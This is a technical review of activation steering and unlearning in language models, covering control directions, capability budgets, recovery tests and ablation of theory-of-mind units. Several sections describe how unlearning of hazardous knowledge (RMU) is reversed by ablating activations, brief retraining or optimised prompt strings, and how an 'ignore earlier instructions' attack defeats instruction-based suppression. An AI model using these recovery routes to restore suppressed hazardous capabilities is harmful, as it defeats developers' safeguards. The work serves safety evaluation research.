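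Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more broadly. They steered three models to answer more harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and then tested them on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is the root mean square change over all the datasets outside the target area:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

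where $P$ is the set of those datasets and $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. Squaring counts unexpected gains as well as losses, and gives large changes extra weight. If three scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 20 points, the average change is 5 points but the entanglement is 10.

Social behaviour and moral or political judgment changed most, whichever property the researchers steered. Social behaviour here means sycophancy, favouring a brand, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. These are dispositions, so the result doesn't show that social reasoning is unusually fragile. Entanglement stayed below 2% for reasoning, which the researchers measured with science questions at two levels of difficulty. A protected set of only such questions would have missed the largest changes. The current version of *SteeringSafety* extends the benchmark to nine areas and 18 datasets.

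Siu and colleagues also tested two ways of limiting side effects. By default, they rejected any direction that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this check, steering was at least as effective at reducing hallucination and producing harmful answers, but entanglement often more than doubled. The second method, conditional steering, reduced entanglement again without making steering less effective at producing harmful answers. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions they used to decide when steering should switch on.

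### Control directions

Steering along a random direction often changes behaviour too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that steered an OLMo model towards or away from social events. At two strengths, a random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.58 and 7.81 percentage points. Steering away from social events lowered it by a further 17.78 and 24.88 points. The random direction therefore accounted for about a quarter of the total fall. The experiment used only one random direction, and another might have had a different effect.

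A control has to match the size of the real edit, but researchers can measure size in several ways. The simplest is to give the two vectors equal length. To compare layers or models, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* recommends setting the length as a fraction $c$ of the typical activation length at that layer. If $\hat d$ is the direction with length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert_\ell\,\hat d.$$

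*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also requires that a direction for a different concept reverse the effect and that random directions not produce it.

Two vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues instead match the average change in the model's predictions on neutral prompts:

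$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

They adjusted the strength of every direction until $\kappa$ was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at its effect on the target behaviour. In Qwen3-14B, the real anti-sycophancy vector then had a larger effect than any of 320 random directions, which had on average 26.5% of its effect.

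Label-shuffled directions are a more demanding control. The researcher makes each one by randomly swapping the two sides of about half the contrast pairs and recomputing the difference in means. This keeps the texts and the method the same and is meant to remove the concept, but Luo and colleagues found that it often doesn't. About a quarter of their 320 shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four, all with cosines above 0.8, had a larger effect than the real vector, so the real vector failed the strict significance test that the researchers had preregistered.

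Shuffling can leave the concept in place. If every pair had the same difference $d$, randomly swapping the two members of some pairs would give a multiple of $d$, which rescaling would turn into either $d$ or $-d$ (unless the swaps cancelled exactly). Real differences vary between pairs, but a large shared component has a similar effect, and adding more pairs doesn't necessarily reduce it. The average over many shuffled directions can therefore be close to zero even when individual ones have strong effects, positive or negative. Researchers should report how closely each shuffled direction aligns with the real one.

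A vector can outperform random directions without being the only one that works, or the best one. In the same experiment, directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect. Outperforming random directions is enough to justify using the vector as a tool, but not to call it the model's direction for sycophancy.

Directional ablation needs a different kind of matched control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually contains very little of any activation, so ablating it changes almost nothing and makes a weak control. A fairer control would ablate a direction, or several together, along which activations vary about as much as they do along the direction being tested, or would match the change in predictions, as Luo and colleagues did.

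### How far a model can be steered within a limit

The most complete test of frozen settings so far comes from Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*. The study treats steering as a search for the largest change in behaviour that keeps capability losses within a budget. It covers contrastive activation addition in four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj steered each of them both towards and away from seven behaviours:

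- sycophancy
- refusal
- hallucination
- corrigibility
- survival instinct
- preference for immediate rewards
- coordination with other AI systems

This gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering.

For each behaviour, Raj used one set of questions to compute the vector and a second set to choose the layer. Raj had to choose the layer by its effect on behaviour alone. Raj then tried different strengths at that layer and measured accuracy on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The budgets allowed accuracy to fall by 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength was acceptable only if the lower confidence bound for the change in accuracy stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks. Raj selected the acceptable strength with the largest effect on behaviour,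 or no steering if no acceptable strength helped, and then kept that choice fixed.

The final test used new questions for both the behaviour and the benchmarks. A setting passed if its effect on behaviour was still reliably above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget.

| Budget | Settings with some steering, out of 56 | Survived both tests | Joint survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
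| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Across the 109 distinct settings, steering raised the probability of the desired answer by nearly the same amount on the new questions (0.124 on average) as on the validation questions (0.125). The main difficulty was staying within the capability budget. With a budget of 1 point, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour, but only 9 passed the new capability tests.

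Some of those failures may be due to uncertainty in the measurements, as Raj acknowledges. For example, an edit might change 6% of a model's answers to 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy would stay the same, but the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy would be more than 1 point below zero, so the setting would fail. Selection probably contributed too, because Raj chose the most effective strength that passed the first capability tests, and some strengths will have passed by luck. If Raj had reported the first set of results as final, readers would not have seen these failures.

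Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control direction, using 20 of each kind. The real vectors moved behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the average for each kind of control was close to zero.

| Control | Settings in which the real vector beat the top 2.5% of controls |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | 105 of 109 |
| Random direction with an equal effect on unrelated predictions | 92 of 109 |
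| Label-shuffled direction | 79 of 109 |

The shuffled directions were the hardest control to beat, even though their average effect was about zero. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that many shuffled directions remain close to the real vector or its opposite. With only 20 directions per control, the cut-off for the top 2.5% is rough, so the averages are stronger evidence that the learned directions matter.

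Limiting losses on the protected benchmarks did not ensure that other abilities were preserved. Raj tested the settings frozen at the 3-point budget on GSM8K, which had not been used to select them, and accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The estimate for any one setting is imprecise because the test had only 64 questions, each worth about 1.6 points. The confidence interval for the change in accuracy was entirely below zero in 14 of the 56 settings and included zero in the other 42. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, and both kinds of damage tended to increase with the size of the edit.

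The fall on GSM8K contrasts with two other studies. Siu and colleagues found reasoning stable, and Goyal and Daumé mostly found no significant loss on GSM8K. The studies used different vectors, strengths and models. GSM8K also requires a chain of written steps, where an early mistake can spoil the answer, whereas Siu and colleagues tested reasoning with multiple-choice questions. Researchers who want to protect reasoning should measure it with both kinds of test.

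Comparing vectors also doesn't reliably predict the side effects. Raj measured how steering one behaviour changed each of the other six. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to shift each other's behaviours the same way, but only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.29). The size of the overlap was almost unrelated to the size of the side effect (a correlation of 0.04). Suppressing a capability could therefore damage a protected ability even if their vectors are nearly perpendicular.

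Steering carried over unevenly to free text. Raj gave the models 24 open prompts for each of three behaviours, and another language model scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

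Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering away from hallucination, which had worked on two-choice questions, slightly raised the hallucination score in free text. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, so small differences may not mean much.

When steered away from refusal, Llama 3.1 had not finished 7 of its 24 responses after 4,096 tokens. When steered towards hallucination, it had not finished 5 of 24. Raj excluded these prompts from all three conditions, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves some of the worst side effects out of the average scores. A study of capability suppression should report how often responses fail to finish alongside its selectivity score.

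All seven behaviours are dispositions, and the study's damage budget covers only benchmarks distant from them. The same procedure would work for false-belief reasoning if researchers replaced the behaviour score with the loss on the target tests and added tests of closely related protected abilities to the budget. They would probably find fewer acceptable settings, because those abilities would share more processing with the target.

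### A plain instruction as a baseline

Steering also needs to be compared with simply telling the model what to do. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested both as ways to stop four Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, from mentioning a concept. The researchers rewrote ordinary requests to encourage the model to bring up the concept. In one condition, they put an instruction to avoid the concept before the request. In the others, they subtracted steering vectors trained in two different ways.

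Another language model gave each response up to 2 points for avoiding the concept, 2 for following the rest of the request and 2 for fluency. The suppression score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a response that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. The instruction did better in every comparison. On the 12-billion-parameter model it scored 1.297, compared with 1.035 for the better steering vector, and on the 27-billion-parameter model it scored 1.258, compared with 1.031.

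Steering did better than the instruction when users told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about the form of a response. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.275 with the instruction and 0.734 with the better steering vector. The larger models were more vulnerable to this attack, apparently because they were also better at following the user's instructions.

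Prompting also did better in a newer comparison, although that comparison tested adding concepts rather than suppressing them. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method also caused more side effects overall. On the 2-billion-parameter model, for example, A-PSR, which learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token, raised the concept score by 1.31 on a two-point scale, while prompting raised it by 0.96. But A-PSR lowered the relevance of the responses by 0.48, while prompting lowered it by 0.11.

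Side effects generally grew with steering strength, so the choice of strength can determine which method looks better. Yang and colleagues therefore compared methods over a range of strengths. When they prompted the 2-billion-parameter model in other languages, the intended effect usually carried over, but the side effects often got worse. Relevance fell more in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods, so protected tests in a single language could miss this damage.

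These results concern mentioning a concept rather than reasoning about it, so they do not show that an instruction could suppress a capability. An instruction to ignore what characters believe would leave the ability in place, so it is a useful comparison for an activation edit. If both cause the same errors on the target tests and leave scores on the same protected tests unchanged, the scores are not evidence that the edit removed anything. A difference could then be found only by trying to restore the ability.

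## Testing whether the capability is gone or only unused

Suppose an edited model reads the story about Tom's keys and names the drawer, where the keys are, instead of the bowl, where Tom left them. The model may no longer work out what Tom believes. It may still work this out in its middle layers without the result reaching the answer. Or it may still be able to give the right answer, but the edit makes it favour another one. All three cases produce the same low score, so to distinguish them, researchers have to try to bring the ability back.

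### What each test can show

| Test | The model no longer infers the belief | It infers the belief, but the result doesn't reach the answer | It could answer correctly but favours another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probes on layers after the edit | Cannot read the belief | Can read it in some layers | Can read it up to the last layers |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Help little | Help little, unless they prompt another method | Often restore the answer |
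| Written reasoning before the answer | Helps only if the model has another method | Can carry the result past the edit | Often restores the answer |
| Brief retraining | Works as slowly as in a model that never had the ability | Works quickly | Works quickly |

These expectations don't always hold. Probes can miss nonlinearly encoded information or detect information that the model doesn't use. The worked examples also need to include true-belief stories, because otherwise the model can copy the pattern of naming the first location.

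*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) describes using a sparse autoencoder to find a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 and then switching it off. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it, and its MMLU score held up. Testing only whether the model produced French would have wrongly suggested that it had lost the language entirely.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to separate the outcomes by repairing the activations directly. They worked with image classifiers and 12 methods of unlearning, which means making a trained model forget chosen data or topics. For each forgotten class, they found the features that respond to it and moved their values in the unlearned model towards those in the original:

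$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\big(h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big).$$

If the later layers recognised the class again, the researchers concluded that the method had suppressed it, not deleted it. In classifiers that had unlearned birds, the repair raised accuracy on birds above 80% for eight of the 12 methods. Accuracy stayed at 0% for a method that resets whole layers.

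The repair may have been too strong, however. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10, so a feature with the value 0 in the unlearned model and 1 in the original ended up at 10. They also applied the repair to a classifier that they had retrained from a general pretrained model without any bird images, and its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 99.6%. They attribute this to bird features left over from pretraining, but an edit that strong might itself give the later layers the information that the picture shows a bird.

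### Long answers give the model more chances

An edited model that answers in one word has one chance to be right. In a longer answer, each token it writes becomes new input and passes through all the layers, including those before the edit. If the model writes "Tom was out when Mia moved them", it can later use that text instead of depending on a belief held only in its activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, similarly found that refusal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, depended on the written reasoning as well as on a direction in the activations.

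Models sometimes also interrupt an answer that has gone wrong and start again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards unrelated topics while they answered 38 "explain how" questions. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while steered towards body positions, it began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Its first attempt scored 0 out of 100 and its second scored 75, although the steering stayed on throughout.

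Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts.

The model can restart its answer just from reading off-topic text, without sensing that someone has edited its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of off-topic answers to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

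The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The model's steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that the correction sets off.

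When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of answers that restarted and improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training a smaller Llama on invented self-corrections made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful. A recovery test should therefore ask the model to check its work, and should score the final answer rather than count phrases like "wait".

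These results may overstate how easily a suppressed capability would return. Off-topic text is easy to recognise, but to notice that "drawer" is wrong, the model needs the inference that the edit was meant to remove. The experiments also added an irrelevant concept at one layer rather than subtracting something the task needed. The results may also understate recovery, because the researchers counted only explicit restarts and would have missed a model that returned to the right answer without announcing one.

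The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, also from 2026, tried to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes state a falsehood. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. The author asked each model what type of bird a caracara is and used five small Python problems to check for general damage. Smaller models said "owl" at steering strengths that left their coding mostly intact, but the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tried on the three smaller models, there was also less room for steering as model size increased.

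This is weak evidence that steering will stop working on large models, because it rests on three questions and a very simple kind of vector, and the author suspects that specific false facts are unusually hard to induce. The author's explanation, that larger models may recall a fact through more layers and with more redundancy, is still relevant to capabilities. If larger models also infer beliefs redundantly, an edit would have to block every route, and strengthening it at one layer might destroy the model's fluency before it blocked them all.

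### RMU and the case for shallow unlearning

Researchers have studied recovery most thoroughly in unlearning. One of the best-known methods is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU changes a model's weights, but it defines the goal in terms of activations. Let $M(x)$ be the activations of the model in training at a chosen layer and $M_0(x)$ those of the original. The training minimises

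$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{x\in\text{forget}}\,\lVert M(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\in\text{retain}}\,\lVert M(x) - M_0(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random unit vector, and $c$ scales it up. The first term pulls activations on hazardous text towards this scaled vector. The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Instead of a random vector, an earlier version of the method used the activations for a prompt calling the model a novice in a topic minus those for a prompt calling it an expert.

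RMU reduced accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions to nearly the 25% expected from guessing, while largely preserving overall MMLU accuracy. The main side effect was a sharp drop in accuracy on related subjects, namely introductory virology and computer security. Linear probes at every layer could recover the answers only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But they also noted that RMU changes only three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

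In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), Arditi examined a published RMU model that produced gibberish when asked about a hazardous topic. Its activations matched the original model's until layer 8, then grew much larger and changed direction. Arditi concluded that RMU mostly works by adding a large amount of junk to the residual stream whenever a hazardous topic comes up. When Arditi removed the junk by directional ablation, the model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. An independent note by duahaulaplanh reports recoveries of 74.2% and 65.8% for Gemma-2-2B.

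Most of the biology knowledge was therefore still in the model, although linear probes had found almost none of it. A low probe score after an edit can mean that the edit obscured the information rather than removed it. The remaining gap suggests that RMU also does some deeper damage. Arditi guessed that training had redirected neurons that used to contribute to the right answers, but a preliminary check was inconclusive.

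One of RMU's developers replied that they had been concerned mainly with people who reach a model through a company's interface and cannot edit its activations, and asked whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. Arditi distinguishes the two by whether the capability itself is affected. Refusal works like a classifier in front of an intact capability, so a jailbreak only has to fool the classifier, while unlearning is supposed to interfere with the capability itself. By that standard RMU falls in between, since bypassing a refusal would not remove the junk from the model's activations, but removing that junk restores much of the knowledge.

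### Relearning

Brief retraining is a stronger test than prompting because it can change any part of the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an RMU model that scored 29.9% on the biology questions. After training on five examples from outside the forgotten material, it scored 62.4%, almost as high as the original model's 64.4%. Five unrelated examples probably didn't teach the model that much biology, so it likely still had most of the knowledge before retraining.

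Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also reversed several kinds of unlearning using small, only loosely related datasets. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that even harmless training data can bring back forgotten content, and attributes this more to shared syntax than to shared subject matter. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with three older methods quickly regained the forgotten material. Its own method slowed the recovery but did not match a model retrained without that material. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes defences that simulate later fine-tuning while training the model to forget.

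A model may also recover an unlearned fact without retraining. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), the model can often still infer the fact from related facts in several steps. Similarly, a model that has lost its usual way of tracking false beliefs might still work out where Tom will look for the keys by reasoning that they were in the bowl when he left, that he saw nothing afterwards, and that people look where they last saw things.

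Recovery can also depend on language. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, so an edit built from English stories to suppress false-belief reasoning needs to be tested in other languages.

### When the test teaches the answer

A recovery test can also reteach an ability that really was gone. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions about some of the invented authors in a standard unlearning dataset. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known because the dataset is newer than the model. The questions must therefore share patterns that help the model guess the answers.

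Prompts can carry information too. In one earlier test, researchers used an automatic search to find a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55% on nearly 1,300 four-choice questions. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information those answers contain and how much the string could hold:

$$1300 \times 0.55 \times \log_2 4 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

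In principle, the string could therefore have held the answers. The estimate is crude, but a separate experiment supports this concern. Putting an optimised string in front of each question raised the score of a model that had never undergone unlearning from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The measured recovery also depends on the answer format. An optimised string brought an unlearned model's accuracy to 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only to 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats and setting a fixed limit on the information each recovery test may add.

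Retraining an edited model to see whether a capability is still there may teach the capability again instead of recovering it. For facts, researchers can limit this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others, since one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. This doesn't work for skills. Training on some false-belief stories is a normal way to learn to answer new ones, so success on new stories could mean either recovery or learning. Comparing how quickly models learn is a better test. If the edited model needs 20 examples to regain its old score, and a similar model that never had the ability needs 2,000 to reach it, the edit left most of the ability in place. A fair comparison model is hard to find, but an earlier training checkpoint of the same model might work.

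Recovery of the score after training on text with no belief questions would be even stronger evidence that the capability was only unused. A failed recovery is weaker evidence that the capability is gone. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) requires that no fine-tuning, probing or other strategy bring the information back, and no finite set of tests can establish that.

### Removing a capability from the weights

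The most direct attempt to remove capabilities rather than facts is a method by Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*. It leaves the original weight matrices alone and trains a small addition to each,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $r$, the rank of their product, is only 2. The training lowers the gap between the log-probabilities of a right answer $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$:

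$$\log p(y^+\mid x) - \log p(y^-\mid x).$$

Other terms keep the additions small and limit their effect on general text. Fu and colleagues applied the method separately to 24 tasks in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the table shows some of these tasks. Before each edit, the model had a perplexity of 11.12 and an average accuracy of 49.7% on a broad set of other questions.

| Target task | Target accuracy before | After | Perplexity after | Broad accuracy after |
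|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 11.11 | 51.6% |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.21 | 48.0% |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 11.29 | 46.0% |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.42 | 37.9% |
| Emotional understanding | 61.3% | 48.4% | 11.20 | 48.0% |
| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.60 | 41.5% |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.04 | 51.9% |
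| Average of all 24 | 67.5% | 41.6% | 13.90 | 47.2% |

Spatial reasoning was the only targeted capability whose score did not fall. It rose 2.5 points, which is probably a single question, since each test set had only about 20 to 40. Most edits reduced fluency only slightly. Perplexity rose by 2.8 on average, but by only about 1.2 when the language generation task is excluded. Common sense was harder to isolate, since removing it lowered broad accuracy by 11.8 points. Theory of mind was not among the tasks. The closest task, emotional understanding, fell 12.9 points, which is only a handful of answers.

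The lowest accuracy scores are the hardest to interpret as lost capabilities. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%. A score far below that, such as the 0% in mathematics, suggests that the model can still tell the answers apart, as with false-belief stories.

The training objective may encourage this. Fu and colleagues describe its aim as making the right and wrong answers equally likely, but the loss keeps falling as the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, the gap in log-probability is 1.1. At equal probabilities the gap is 0, and with the two values swapped it is −1.1, which gives a lower loss. In one of their examples, the model went from preferring the right name by 0.312 to preferring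 the wrong one by 0.224. They interpret this as a lost ability, but it looks more like a reversed preference. Penalising the size of the gap in either direction would avoid the problem.

Fu and colleagues did not test whether the suppressed ability could be recovered. Each edit has rank 2, so another rank-2 change could cancel it, and brief retraining might produce one. Their experiments show that small weight changes can lower scores on a chosen task with modest side effects, but the ability may still be there.

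### Edits that switch off and edits that travel

A run-time edit is an extra step in the program that runs the model. If someone copies the weights and runs them without that step, the capability is back in full. This can help a company that serves a model through its own interface, because the company can suppress a capability for most users, leave it on for approved ones, and remove the edit if it causes trouble. Li and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for unlearning, in which vetted users get the original model.

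A change to the weights is present in every copy of the edited model, whether it comes from RMU, SCALPEL or folding a projection into the matrices. Removing it takes some retraining or a copy of the original model, so the change offers little protection if the original is already public. Editing the model before its first release helps more, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop people from retraining hazardous knowledge into an open model.

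Making an edit permanent does not by itself make it more selective. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, compared run-time edits to biology features with RMU. Setting a feature to zero did not work, so they had to push it to negative values. Editing several features at once made the model fail questions on several topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) later got much better results by applying such edits only when the input required them.

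The two kinds of edit need different recovery tests. For a run-time edit on a company's own servers, the tests should measure what users can recover by prompting, including with worked examples, long answers and other languages. If outsiders will hold the weights, the tests also have to include retraining and edits to the activations. Developers often compress a model before they deploy it, and compression changes the same weights that the edit did, so they should repeat the tests on the compressed version.

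## Experiments that weaken or strengthen social reasoning

Researchers have both lowered and raised language models' scores on theory-of-mind tests. To weaken the ability, they switched off individual units or changed individual weights. Experiments that edited activations along a direction derived from contrast pairs mostly tried to improve social reasoning, so the evidence on whether such a direction can remove it is largely indirect.

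### Switching off units that respond to stories about minds

In the broadest attempt to weaken social reasoning, Tsvilodub and colleagues ran an ablation study on 20 models from the Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether models use the same internal parts for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Accuracy on the two kinds of task had correlated at 0.68 across 48 models, but strong models tend to do well at most things, so the researchers also looked for shared parts inside the models.

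They worked with units, where a unit is a single coordinate of one layer's output. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run target stories, which call for reasoning about a mind, and control stories, which do not. Record every unit at the last token before the answer.
2. Measure how clearly each unit separates the two kinds of story.
3. Select the units with a statistically significant difference. If these make up more than 1% of all units, keep only the 1% with the clearest differences.
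4. Set the selected units to zero and test the model. As a control, do the same with an equal number of units that barely distinguish the stories.

The measure in the second step is a t-statistic. For stories that are not matched in pairs, it is

$$t = \frac{\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}},$$

where $\bar a^{+}$ and $\bar a^{-}$ are the unit's average activations on target and control stories, $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are the variances, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of stories. The numerator is one coordinate of the difference-in-means vector, so the method starts from the same information as steering. But it then zeroes whole coordinates, which also removes anything else they encode, and it can miss a direction that has small components in thousands of coordinates. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates each, 1% is about 1,300 units.

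The stories came in four sets.

| Story set | Target stories | Control stories |
|---|---|---|
| Latent beliefs | Characters with false beliefs, or with desires that events do not satisfy | Outdated photographs, descriptions of people and things, mechanical causes |
| Game beliefs | Why a player in a money game made a choice | How much money a player ends up with |
| Communicative intent | Deceptive and ironic remarks | Literal and meaningless remarks |
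| Moral intent | Decisions that knowingly harm someone else | Decisions that accidentally harm the person who makes them |

The researchers selected units eight times for each model. Four selections used one story set each, and a fifth used all the sets together. The other three were stricter, requiring each unit to separate every kind of target story from every kind of control story.

For each model, the target tests were 19 to 24 datasets on theory of mind and pragmatics. The two protected tests, BLiMP and SNLI, covered basic language. In BLiMP, a model has to prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair, and in SNLI it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

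### Most of the damage also occurred in the control

Tsvilodub and colleagues summarised the results with a regression over all models and selections. Such regressions normally measure effects in log-odds, so the change in percentage points for a given coefficient depends on the starting score. The last column of the table converts each coefficient to percentage points for a model that starts at 70%. An effect is credible if its 95% interval excludes zero.

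| Prediction | Coefficient (95% interval) | Did it hold? | Points lost from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind scores fall | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes | 5.5 |
| They fall more than under control ablation | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes | 1.3 |
| Pragmatic scores fall | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes | 6.6 |
| They fall more than under control ablation | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes | 1.5 |
| Basic language scores do not fall | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes, no credible fall | 2.8 |
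| Pragmatic scores fall more than basic language scores | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No | 3.7 |

If zeroing the selected units reduced theory of mind performance by 0.25, only 0.06 more than zeroing the control units did, then zeroing the control units must have reduced it by about 0.19. So about three quarters of the damage came from switching off that many units, regardless of which ones. The share is about the same for pragmatic reasoning.

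Even the remaining quarter may not be specific to social reasoning. The control matched the number of units zeroed but not how much zeroing them disturbs the model. Units that respond strongly to the stories may have larger activations or matter more for everything the model does. Zero may also be an abnormal value for them, a concern Marshall and colleagues raised about directional ablation.

The basic language tests could have settled this, but their result is too uncertain. The best estimate is a loss about half the size of the theory of mind loss, and the interval includes both a small gain and a loss larger than the average theory of mind loss. The last prediction also failed because of this uncertainty, since the researchers could not show that the ablation hurt pragmatic reasoning more than it hurt basic language.

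The result also depended heavily on the stories. Only the selections from the latent-belief and game stories damaged theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning more than the control did, and the stricter latent-belief selection did so only marginally. The units from the game stories also credibly lowered basic language scores, so the ordinary latent-belief selection appears the most selective.

The moral-intent stories again show that a clear difference in activations does not mean the model relies on it. The researchers repeatedly selected units using 90% of the stories and tested them on the other 10%. The units still distinguished the two kinds of story in at least nine of ten rounds, one of the best results of any set. But zeroing them did no more damage than zeroing the control units.

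Tsvilodub and colleagues call the failure of the communicative-intent units puzzling, but the answer options may explain it. In that set, the model had to classify remarks as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, so target and control stories always had different correct answers. Many of the selected units were in the last layers, where activations correspond closely to the next word, so these units may have encoded the words "ironic" and "deceitful" rather than an inference about the speaker.

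The fall in pragmatic scores could be a success or a side effect, depending on which abilities the ablation is meant to suppress. The ATOMS framework includes understanding irony in theory of mind. But if the aim is to suppress only predictions from false beliefs, the model should still understand irony, and this ablation damaged that ability at least as much as theory of mind.

### Entity tracking fell too

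A more demanding protected test gave different results. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 13 of the models 670 entity-tracking questions that don't involve minds. In each, a text describes the contents of several boxes and the model has to say what one of them contains. They also tested analogies, such as completing "clothing is to jacket as bird is to ...".

Zeroing the latent-belief or game units hurt entity tracking about as much as it hurt theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning. For most selections of units, entity tracking declined the most. Performance on analogies declined less or changed in a different way, so the damage was not simply a general loss of reasoning.

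Weaker object tracking could explain much of the fall in theory-of-mind scores. To predict where Tom will look for his keys, a model has to retain the information that they were in the bowl before Mia moved them. A model that loses track of objects will fail such questions even if it reasons about beliefs as well as before.

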